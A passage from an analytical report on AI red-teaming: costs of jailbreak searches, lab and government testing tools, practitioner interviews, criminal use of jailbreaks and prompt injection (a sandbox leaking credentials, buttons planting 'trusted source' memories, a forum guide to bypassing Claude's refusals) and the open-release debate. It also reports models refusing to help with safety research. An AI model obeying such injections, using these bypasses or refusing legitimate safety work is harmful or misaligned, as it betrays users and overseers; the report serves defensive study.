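where K is the number of additional calls to the target after the first and N is the maximum allowed. An attack that succeeds immediately scores 1, one that uses half of its allowance scores 0.95, and one that uses all of it scores 0.8. The average over all goals is the cost-aware success rate.

Menon and Cheng tested three methods on three small open models, using the 100 goals from JailbreakBench. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR and a one-message method had similar ordinary success rates, at 60.00% and 60.82%. After the discount, PAIR's rate fell to 48.00% and the one-message method's did not change. GCG's score fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

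The idea is useful, but the scores are a poor measure of the resources an attack actually uses. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its success rate on all three models, so every success received the maximum penalty. In these experiments PAIR always used its full 20 rounds, so the score couldn't distinguish goals it reached early from those that took longer. The limit also differs between methods, so a success at the end of PAIR's 20 rounds gets the same penalty as one at the end of GCG's 250.

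GCG also needs the target's weights, so an attacker can run it on a private copy that no company monitors. The number of messages sent to a company's own system would better measure the risk of detection. It could be reported next to the success rate, with no need to choose the size of a penalty.

### What defenders spend

OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 was much larger than any of these attacks. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. A single A100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020, would need about 80 years to do the same work. At an assumed $1.50 per hour, the search would have cost about $1 million, some 70 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200.

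OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its abilities. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% using the jailbreak. OpenAI then improved the safeguards, and the success rate for this attack fell to 0%. That result doesn't show how many other faults remain.

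Before the launch, human testers at the UK AI Security Institute examined the safeguards over several rounds and found other universal jailbreaks for computer crime every time. They often needed only hours, and some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as developing software exploits. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar attacks.

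Even at several hundred dollars per hour, a few hours of an expert's time would cost less than $14,200. However, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had worked on these faults. The institute's testers could also read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that enforced it, and they saw immediately which messages the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would have to discover all this by trial and error, at the risk of losing accounts.

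The institute's earlier records suggest that expert attacks have become more time-consuming. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The comparison comes from a review of two years of testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates that review to December 2025.

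In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on these tests, said the team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse in one model. At an assumed $150 per hour, that would be $750 of labour. He attributed the improvement to companies' investment in separate classifiers and extra training, not to the models' growing abilities. Robustness varied widely between companies and subjects, and the team had broken every leading model it had tested.

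Companies also pay for attacks through prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, according to Kahn. The prizes in the 2025 arena worked out to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per successful attack. The prices are low because contestants do most of the work for little money. Even if the 50 most active contestants had split all the prizes equally, each would have received only $800.

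Such labour may become harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first contest, clever attackers could usually break even the best-protected models in about a day and some open Chinese models in minutes.

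Defences also cost the developer money to run, even on harmless conversations. The model that Miah and colleagues trained writes an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn in ordinary conversations before it answers. A rival defence, STAIR, wrote 594 and also refused many legitimate requests. In one test of harmless but sensitive questions, STAIR fully answered 44.1%, compared with 93.2% for the unprotected model and 93.0% for Miah and colleagues' model. OpenAI accepts a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models but sometimes obstruct legitimate users. OpenAI gives those users an easy way to retry with a less capable model.

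### Whose costs fall more?

Cheaper tools help both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, while a developer would like to find them all.

Suppose a model has ten universal jailbreaks that are equally hard to find, and finding any particular one by random search costs $1,000 on average. An attacker who needs only one of the ten pays $100 on average. A developer who wants to find all ten pays about $2,930 on average, because the last few take the longest to find. If better tools halve the price of each attempt, both totals halve, and the developer still pays about 29 times as much as the attacker.

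Lower prices probably do more to increase the number of possible attackers than to help the largest developers. OpenAI could already afford a huge search before prices fell any further. Someone with $200 could not have afforded the $719 that FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5 without screening, but screening reduced the estimate to $102. Lower prices also help small companies and independent researchers, who can now test a model for a few dollars.

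Defenders benefit more from reuse. A developer can run a saved collection of attacks on every new release. A repair protects all the model's users at once and can make the attacker's investment worthless the same day. Even an incomplete repair helps. If the developer in the example fixes nine of the ten faults, the attacker's expected cost rises from $100 to $1,000.

Attack programs have become cheaper and better since 2023, yet the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed much longer to break newer models. Safeguards seem to have added more effort to an attack than better methods saved, at least on models whose developers had invested heavily in them. The institute's evidence is limited to expert testers up to late 2025, and no comparable measurements over time exist for automated attacks.

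If several models are capable enough for the task, an attacker can choose the one that is cheapest to break, however much the other models' developers have spent on safeguards. For chemical threats, Grok 4.5's $102 would therefore matter more than the $14,200 bound for Claude Fable 5. For biological threats, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so switching between them would not have helped.

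## Who uses the tools for testing: company statements, government practice and surveys

Anyone can download garak or PyRIT without telling the developers what they plan to do with it, so nobody has a list of users. Evidence about who uses such tools comes from documents that AI companies publish with their models, claims by sellers and investors, a consultant's account of daily work, and interviews with testers. According to these sources, the largest AI laboratories mostly attack their models with private programs, while the free tools are more common among companies and consultants who test products built on somebody else's model.

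### AI laboratories

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the company's testing practice in detail. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also used outside testers, whose results it considers when deciding whether to launch a model.

In rewind-attacker, one of Anthropic's own tools, a language model without the usual safety training tries to get the protected model to carry out a computer attack, such as stealing data from a test machine. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, learns when a safeguard has blocked one, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. An automated test then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, so a convincing but useless answer doesn't count. Anthropic uses the results to compare releases, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

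To test for prompt injection, Anthropic relies on Gray Swan, whose attack program, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on extra filters for injected instructions, the figures fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

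The same model looked far safer when tested against a fixed collection of attacks, Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people wrote for its public competitions. On the benchmark's coding tasks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 without the extra filters. The two results aren't directly comparable because the scenarios and the number of attempts differ, but Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security.

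Two contractors also tested the safeguards against hacking. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, its testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. These sessions took a lot of manual work, so people still contributed something that the laboratory's automated attackers had not.

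OpenAI describes a similar practice but gives fewer details. For GPT-6 Astra, it retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and used its "latest internal red-teaming attackers" to check that the model had improved. It had also used the results of its automated search for universal jailbreaks to strengthen GPT-5.6. Outsiders have no access to GPT-Red and can't rerun these tests as they could a garak scan, so they have to trust the company's account.

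### Petri

Petri is an exception because Anthropic uses it and also released it for free in October 2025. An "auditor" model holds long conversations with the target, simulating the users and the results of any tools, and a judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic says a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Only some of this testing counts as attacking a model. Petri checks whether the target cooperates with harmful requests, but it also looks for unprompted deception and flattery.

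Anthropic says in its announcement of Petri's third version that the tool has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The September 2026 system card describes a larger automated audit with the same structure, which used about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions per model. Petri 2.0 used 362 scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, according to the reference page *Petri*, which calls the tool a smaller public version of the internal audit.

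Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the Petri transcripts for Mythos Preview, while Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of the model under test, judged the September audit. A judge from the same family may share the target's blind spots. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, and they don't determine whether it releases one. It released Mythos 5.1 even though the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

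A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to counter this, along with 70 new scenarios. An add-on to the third version runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others in the industry will see the results as neutral. OpenAI, by contrast, bought Promptfoo, which had been independent.

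### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-documented outside user of Petri. Anthropic says the institute made the tool a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes tests of this kind, in which four leading models worked as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

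The institute's jailbreak testing also helped OpenAI strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards. Governments also help make the tools. The UK institute developed Inspect and worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Gray Swan and model developers on the benchmark of 1,804 injection attacks. Anthropic now reports results from that benchmark when it launches a model.

A government project in China used a much simpler method. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed an outside expert who had tested a government-developed chatbot. The expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

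### Companies that build on models, and Promptfoo's numbers

Promptfoo's developers have published more figures about their users than most, but the figures seem to conflict. Webster and D'Angelo gave one set in July 2025, when they announced new investment in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*. Insight Partners' press release about the same investment, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), gave a lower number of developers. The founders published much higher figures in March 2026, when they announced the sale to OpenAI, but The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported the sale with the July figures.

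| Date | Source | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Webster and D'Angelo | Over 125,000 use the free framework | More than 30 run the platform in production |
| July 2025 | Insight Partners | Over 100,000 use the free tools | More than 30 have adopted it |
| March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo | Over 350,000 have used it; 130,000 are active each month | Teams at more than 25% rely on it |
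| March 2026 | OpenAI | | Over 25% trust it |

The figure of 350,000 is cumulative, so it includes people who tried Promptfoo once and never came back. It isn't clear whether the 125,000 from July 2025 is cumulative too. If it is, the total nearly tripled in eight months. If it counts monthly users, their number grew by only about 4%, to 130,000.

The two counts of companies using Promptfoo are also hard to compare. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, four times the number in July. But the July figure counts companies that ran Promptfoo's commercial platform in production, while the later one counts any company where a team relies on Promptfoo, perhaps only on the free program. The number of paying customers may have grown much less than fourfold.

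Like the star counts, these figures don't show how many people used Promptfoo to attack a model. Promptfoo says on its website that teams at Anthropic and Google use the tool, a claim The Next Web repeats, but this doesn't show whether they use it for attacks either. Those teams could also have no part in the decision to release a model.

Other evidence shows how vendors expect companies to use the tools. OpenAI directs developers to Promptfoo to find risks before they deploy an application, and sells a managed service to large companies. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, describes a hypothetical team that has just launched an internal chatbot when the security staff ask whether anyone has checked it for jailbreaks. It then shows how to run a first scan on hardware the company already owns.

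Researchers' lists of popular tools add little to the catalogues. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* names PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted, and *AVISE* (2026), a paper about another testing framework, has a similar list. A tool's inclusion in these lists does not show that many companies use it routinely.

### What still takes a consultant's time

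Geoff Walton, who tests clients' software for the security firm TrustedSec, writes in *LLMHaxor Update* (2026) that in 2025 testers had to write an adapter before they could use PyRIT or a similar framework on a client's application. Since then, garak and a newer tool, Augustus, have made this easier. Testers can often just edit a message template or ask a language model to write the adapter.

The tool must also stay logged in, so it has to obtain access tokens (temporary digital passes) and detect when they expire. Suppose the airline's chatbot answers only passengers who have signed in, and the login expires after 200 of 1,000 prompts. The application will answer the other 800 with a request to log in, and a detector that checks for harmful text will record all 800 as passes.

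Badly formatted messages can also spoil a test without the testers noticing. Walton warns that testers may find they weren't testing the layer of the application they intended. For example, an ordinary input check might reject every prompt before it reaches the model.

Some clients require consultants to do all testing on a machine the client supplies, possibly without internet access. Most attack tools depend on many other programs, so consultants usually install them on a virtual machine and copy it for each job, but these clients may not allow this. Walton praises the AI features of Burp Suite, a widely used program for testing websites, but these clients may also forbid those features because they rely on a model that runs elsewhere.

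Walton's tool, LLMHaxor, works with Burp Suite and small language models that run on an ordinary processor, and it requires no special permissions. It needed an update because many chatbots now send their replies over WebSockets, a type of connection that the original version couldn't test.

This is one consultant's experience, described in a post promoting the consultant's own tool. But the problems are specific, and they add a cost that most published prices for attacks leave out, because those prices are calculated for a program that can already reach its target.

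### Academic researchers

Most published research on red teaming uses automated methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) collected 190 works on automated red teaming, 83% of the total, and 38 manual exercises. The collection excludes fixed jailbreak templates and some white-box methods. It also covers only public reports, and companies have less reason to publish routine manual tests than researchers have to publish new programs.

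In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues asked 22 people how they create, reuse and evaluate collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and one was in high school. The researchers had invited 16 people from industry, but only three took part. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, an approach also used in PAIR and TAP. They cared about attack success rates and about covering many kinds of prompt without producing thousands of near-copies.

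Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages rather than conversations, although participants thought longer exchanges mattered too. This may have changed since the interviews. One participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so some of the answers probably date from 2024 or early 2025.

These researchers use attacks mainly to publish methods and compare models, which affects the software they produce. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming tools are largely research code, which often lacks regular maintenance and can't handle tests at the scale companies need. This is less true of garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, which are backed by companies.

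### What working red teamers say

The interviews by Ren and colleagues come closer to showing daily practice in companies. The team spoke to 17 people in China, two of them in trial interviews. Of the other 15, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing firms and two had roles in government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

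Eleven of these 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools didn't fit their needs, performed poorly or weren't accurate. One tester at a social media company said that a person still had to judge some content. That is reasonable, since simple automated judges often make mistakes.

Some testers did automate part of the work. One needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, and had ChatGPT rewrite single items into many versions. The whole team adopted the method, which didn't require a specialised attack tool.

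These answers don't contradict Promptfoo's figures, because Promptfoo counts developers who run a program for any purpose, while Ren and colleagues asked testers what they depend on. The groups also differ, since many of the interviewees were looking for harmful content in Chinese products. Users of the puzzle site Crucible also automated only 5.2% of cases, although they had sample code to start from. A tool's availability is therefore a poor guide to how much people use it.

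Neither interview study can show what share of the industry uses automated tools. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal contacts, and their figure of 11 out of 15 comes from a small sample. Their findings do agree with Walton's account that a general tool often fits a particular product badly.

Better tools wouldn't remove every obstacle. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when repairs are expensive. A tester at an outside firm recalled a boss hinting that the defending team ought to win. Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help testers get their findings taken seriously. This is plausible because a manager will find it harder to dismiss a failure that anyone can reproduce.

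### Do laws drive the testing?

According to *AVISE*, the EU AI Act and a US executive order both treat adversarial testing as a necessity. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make a similar point and name Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU Act is still in force, but it explicitly requires only developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to conduct and document adversarial testing, and it doesn't prescribe a particular tool.

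The most direct evidence of a link between law and testing at a large laboratory comes from Anthropic, which uses outside testers under a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. These rules may have made Anthropic's testing more formal and better documented, but they can't be why the testing began, because the company was already paying hundreds of people to attack its chatbot in 2022, before the act or the code existed.

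Elsewhere, there is less evidence that people test models because of a law. One of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, a PhD student in Spain, was working on ways to check models against the EU Act. When OpenAI announced the Promptfoo purchase, it said that records of testing would help companies meet growing expectations about governance and compliance. This shows what OpenAI thinks its customers will pay for, but it isn't evidence that a law has changed what they do.

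The clearest sign that rules affect testing comes from the interviews in China, where the rules seem to have narrowed it. At one social media company, each of the four team members covered a different set of keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", because being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Such a company could automate its keyword checks very cheaply but would still miss any harm that wasn't on the list.

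## What is known of use by attackers, and the dispute over open release

Criminals and state-backed hackers jailbreak language models and inject instructions into them, but there is little public evidence that they use tools like garak or PyRIT to do it. In most of the documented cases, they wrote a jailbreak by hand and reused it, bought access from someone else, or copied a ready-made instruction. These cases don't prove that attackers avoid the tools, because an attack tool rarely leaves traces that identify it.

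### Reports from AI companies

The closest thing to an automated campaign against AI systems appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal injected instructions into a sandbox, an isolated environment that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The sandbox returned its stored credentials, including the vendor's keys to models from several providers. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. AI agents carried out much of the operation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a program wrote the injections or how many of the 30 attacks succeeded.

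Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* (2026) describes simpler jailbreaks. State-sponsored hackers told Gemini that it was a security expert and made up a story about auditing a router. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, uses a fixed prompt to give Gemini a harmless role and then ask it where to tap on the victim's screen. Every infected phone can send this prompt automatically, but a person could have written it. Google concluded that in early 2026 attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core security of leading models. Google makes one of those models, and its conclusion covers only the attacks it could see.

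*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which used customers' leaked credentials to get into AI services. Some members wrote software to bypass the services' safeguards, others adapted and sold it, and the buyers made forbidden images, often sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft named four alleged developers in a lawsuit. SiliconANGLE (2025) identifies one of the programs as de3u, which generates pictures with OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. The security news site teiss reports that a GitHub repository associated with de3u is no longer available. A tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers said that one of the network's services had more than 3,500 users, but it came when suspected members were blaming each other.

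The clearest case of a public tool for injecting instructions involves marketing departments. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 real businesses. When a visitor to a company's website clicks a button that offers an AI summary of the page, the visitor's own assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant may favour the company in later conversations.

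Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code that adds such buttons to a website. CiteMET lets a website owner use a known attack without understanding how it works, much as a scanner does for a tester, but it doesn't search for new attacks. Microsoft counted attempts and found that their success varied between assistants and over time.

The table lists public tools that these companies and news reports have connected with attackers or marketers. Most of them don't attack a model.

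| Tool | Users | What it does | Does it attack a model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteMET | Companies promoting themselves | Adds buttons that put instructions in an assistant's memory | Yes, with a ready-made instruction | Microsoft |
| de3u | Storm-2139 | Generates images with DALL-E 3 | Allegedly, an image model | SiliconANGLE |
| Claude-Relay-Service and CLI-Proxy-API | A group linked to China | Pool many accounts with AI providers | No | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
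| Hexstrike and Strix | A group with suspected links to China | Use AI to find security holes in computer systems | No | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| PentAGI and similar programs | Criminals and a political activist | Use AI agents to break into computer systems | No | Anthropic |

The account-pooling programs can still make jailbreaking easier, because if a provider blocks one of 50 accounts, the attacker can carry on with the other 49.

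### Trim's handmade jailbreaks

A Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim built a commercial hacking product on jailbroken Claude models, apparently without using a program to find the jailbreaks. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that Trim posted a guide on a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026. The guide described six techniques for getting past the refusals of Claude Opus. One was to begin with innocent professional questions so that the model would take the user for a security auditor. Trim claimed that another worked 90% of the time.

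On 21 June, Trim introduced AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for security holes and produces a report in under ten minutes. It combines 14 conventional scanning tools with two language models. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious findings, and the open model GLM-5 writes the report. Opus runs under an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model), which Trim said came from a leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5.

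Software does the scanning, but a person seems to have done the jailbreaking. Maor describes techniques to be typed by hand and a prompt built into the product, but no program that judges failed jailbreaks or tries new ones. The product automates only the sending, one of the four jobs in an attack.

Maor relies on Trim's forum posts, which were partly advertising, so this evidence doesn't show how well the product works or how many people use it. Maor dates the first post to 13 March, but Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March.

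Trim's guide also explained what to do if Claude kept refusing. Readers could switch to one of several other models, or rent a server for $3 an hour and run a version of GLM-5 with its restrictions removed. An attacker with an unrestricted model doesn't need to jailbreak it, which may be one reason tools like PAIR and TAP don't appear in these cases.

Criminals can also buy jailbreaks instead of finding them. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals, resells jailbroken access to Grok. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes people discussing alleged jailbreaks of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within a week of the models' release. One person using an automated search could supply such a market, and the customers' prompts would not reveal that the jailbreaks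 were found automatically.

### What decoy servers record

Security companies set up decoy servers that look like poorly protected AI models and record everyone who connects. So far, the visitors have mostly been looking for working models rather than attacking them.

Decoys run by GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses accounted for 80,469 of them over eleven days. They sent greetings and harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 model endpoints. GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was looking for badly configured servers that would give free access to commercial models.

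Zenity Labs saw similar activity between 22 February and 3 June 2026. Its decoys received about 60,000 requests that only checked whether a model was running, from 235 addresses. Another 446 requests asked the model to identify itself. Some visitors also tried to extract the model's hidden instructions, a simple form of prompt injection, but Zenity Labs does not count these attempts separately. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one address sent the same greeting to eight models 2,619 times each, or almost 21,000 requests.

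Some attackers have hijacked exposed models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over such models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. This steals computing power, and the attacker may not need to get past any refusal by the model.

### Injected instructions on the web

Researchers can look for indirect prompt injections by searching public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches and discarded tutorials and news articles about the subject. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

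Website operators had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites, while users had added only 1.8%, for example in comments. Many of the injections were attempts to protect content or detect AI visitors, and the most common type was an instruction to output random numbers. When they included pages from two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections in total, 95% of which followed 54 templates. People were evidently copying one another or using the same software.

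Few of the injections were likely to work. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models also received the page's structure, which helps separate its parts, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts at self-promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away. One promotional injection seemed to come from an automated marketing program. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying numbers, so the increase could represent only a few pages. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025.

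Both searches began with familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Text from the most capable tools might not contain these phrases, because GCG produces gibberish and an attacker model can write an injection that reads like ordinary text. The searches were therefore poorly suited to finding it. They also couldn't cover private emails and documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to place an injection.

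### Why the evidence is thin

An AI provider sees the prompts it receives but usually not the program that sent them. It could recognise garak's published prompts if an attacker sent them unchanged, but a person could have copied them from a website without running garak. A prompt written by an attacker model looks much like one written by a human. If an attacker develops a jailbreak against an open model on their own computer, the provider sees only the finished attack.

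Attackers also hide among legitimate customers. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen API keys, so the requests seemed to come from the keys' owners.

Identifying the software may not show whether a tester or an attacker is using it. In the smaller campaign that GreyNoise reported, 99% of the attacks shared a technical signature that pointed to one program, probably Nuclei, which checks servers for known flaws. GreyNoise thought the people responsible were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters. Trim's product also contains Nuclei.

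Finally, companies decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A criminal's failed attempt to use an old jailbreak collection against Claude would be unlikely to qualify. Companies also have reasons not to publicise attacks that still work.

Together, these problems make it easy to miss a tool. Suppose providers can identify the tool in 5% of the cases where an attacker uses one. Even if the attackers in ten published cases had all used such tools, there would be a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten reports named one.

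### The arguments over release

Open release helps defenders who can't afford to build their own tools. OpenAI can train GPT-Red, and Anthropic can hire Gray Swan, but a small company with a customer-service chatbot needs a tool it can download. Outsiders can also check an open tool, as Fujitsu's researchers did when they measured the errors of garak's judges.

The main objection to open release is that garak and PyRIT work just as well without the target's consent. An attacker gets the same attacks and updates as a tester. An attacker can also use a published attack at once, while developers need time to reproduce the fault, fix it and persuade customers to switch to the new version.

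Publishing an attack tends to help criminals use it sooner and developers fix it sooner, so the effect on users depends on how much it speeds up each. Suppose that after publication, criminals start using the attack in 10 days and the developer fixes the fault in 30, leaving users exposed for 20 days. Without publication, the criminals might find the attack themselves after 150 days and the developer might fix the fault after 200, leaving users exposed for 50 days. Publication is better in that case. But if the criminals would have needed 190 days to find the attack, secrecy would be better, because users would be exposed for only 10 days.

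Telling the developer privately and publishing after the repair can avoid the exposure. This is harder when the same attack works on many companies' models, because publication has to wait for the slowest developer. Private disclosure also doesn't settle what to do with a program that searches for attacks, such as TAP. A repair can make a list of old prompts useless, but someone with the program can run it again on the repaired model.

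### How long published attacks keep working

Exact attack prompts seem to stop working fairly quickly on the best-defended models. None of the human attacks from the late-2025 arena worked on GPT-5.6 the following summer, and the fixed templates and encodings in Franco's study hardly ever worked on recent Claude models. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it could no longer reproduce several earlier injection problems in its Copilot assistant, but it didn't say how long the fixes had taken.

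A general type of attack can keep working longer than a single prompt, because an attacker can reword it. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of fake-reasoning attacks fell from at least 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, about eight months later. OpenAI didn't reduce the rate to zero, and other developers might take longer to make similar progress, because OpenAI had an unusually strong attacker to train against.

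Search methods last longest. Researchers published TAP in 2023, and it was still finding working attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026.

An attack's age matters much less against old models. In 2026, three years after GCG was published, it still worked almost every time on Vicuna. Developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a published attack may work on those copies for as long as anyone uses them.

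These comparisons cover a few points in time, so they don't show how many days or weeks an attack typically keeps working. They do suggest that publishing an attack is safest when developers can quickly replace the model it targets, and riskiest when it targets products that still run on old models.

Attackers can also be slow to adopt published attacks. Google found that the data-theft prompts of 2025 were not in wide use by February 2026, which suggests that publishing an attack doesn't automatically lead criminals to use it. But attackers do adopt free software that saves them work. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reports that widely available AI programs are helping hackers get into company networks within hours.

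### Four decisions about release

The case for releasing garak openly is strong. Many of its attacks were already public, and fixed prompts rarely work on the best-protected models, so a skilled attacker gains little. A company that uses an older or weaker model can learn a lot from the same prompts. An unskilled attacker can also learn a lot from them, but would find many of them on the web anyway.

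PyRIT is a harder case because it can direct an attacker model through a long conversation and produce new attacks. Still, researchers had already published such methods, often with code. Withdrawing PyRIT now would take a convenient tool away from testers, but the methods would still be available.

FAR.AI published success counts and prices on its leaderboard but redacted details of the attacks. Customers can see which models are easier to break, which gives the models' developers a reason to improve them. However, outsiders can't fully check the results, and an attacker can use the ranking to choose which model to try first. The ranking probably does little harm, because an attacker could learn the same thing with a few hundred dollars of testing.

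OpenAI kept GPT-Red internal and says this keeps the malicious abilities it trained into the model away from attackers. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous for anyone else to use, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes in its announcement.

OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-Red private is easier to defend than withholding garak would be. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, and other companies' products may depend on such models for years. Keeping it private denies criminals a tool that few of them could afford to train. Repairs can also lag behind attacks, as with the vending machine, whose new safeguards were still in testing when OpenAI described the successful attacks on it.

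OpenAI can also change its mind later, but a developer who has already released a tool cannot. In November 2026, the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI program for breaking into computer systems, after hackers used it to automate attacks. Independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

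Training against GPT-Red has made OpenAI's models more robust, but smaller developers can't do the same because OpenAI hasn't released it, and their users face the same injections. OpenAI could reduce this disadvantage without releasing the model by running it against other companies' products at their request and giving each company only the attacks that worked on its own products.
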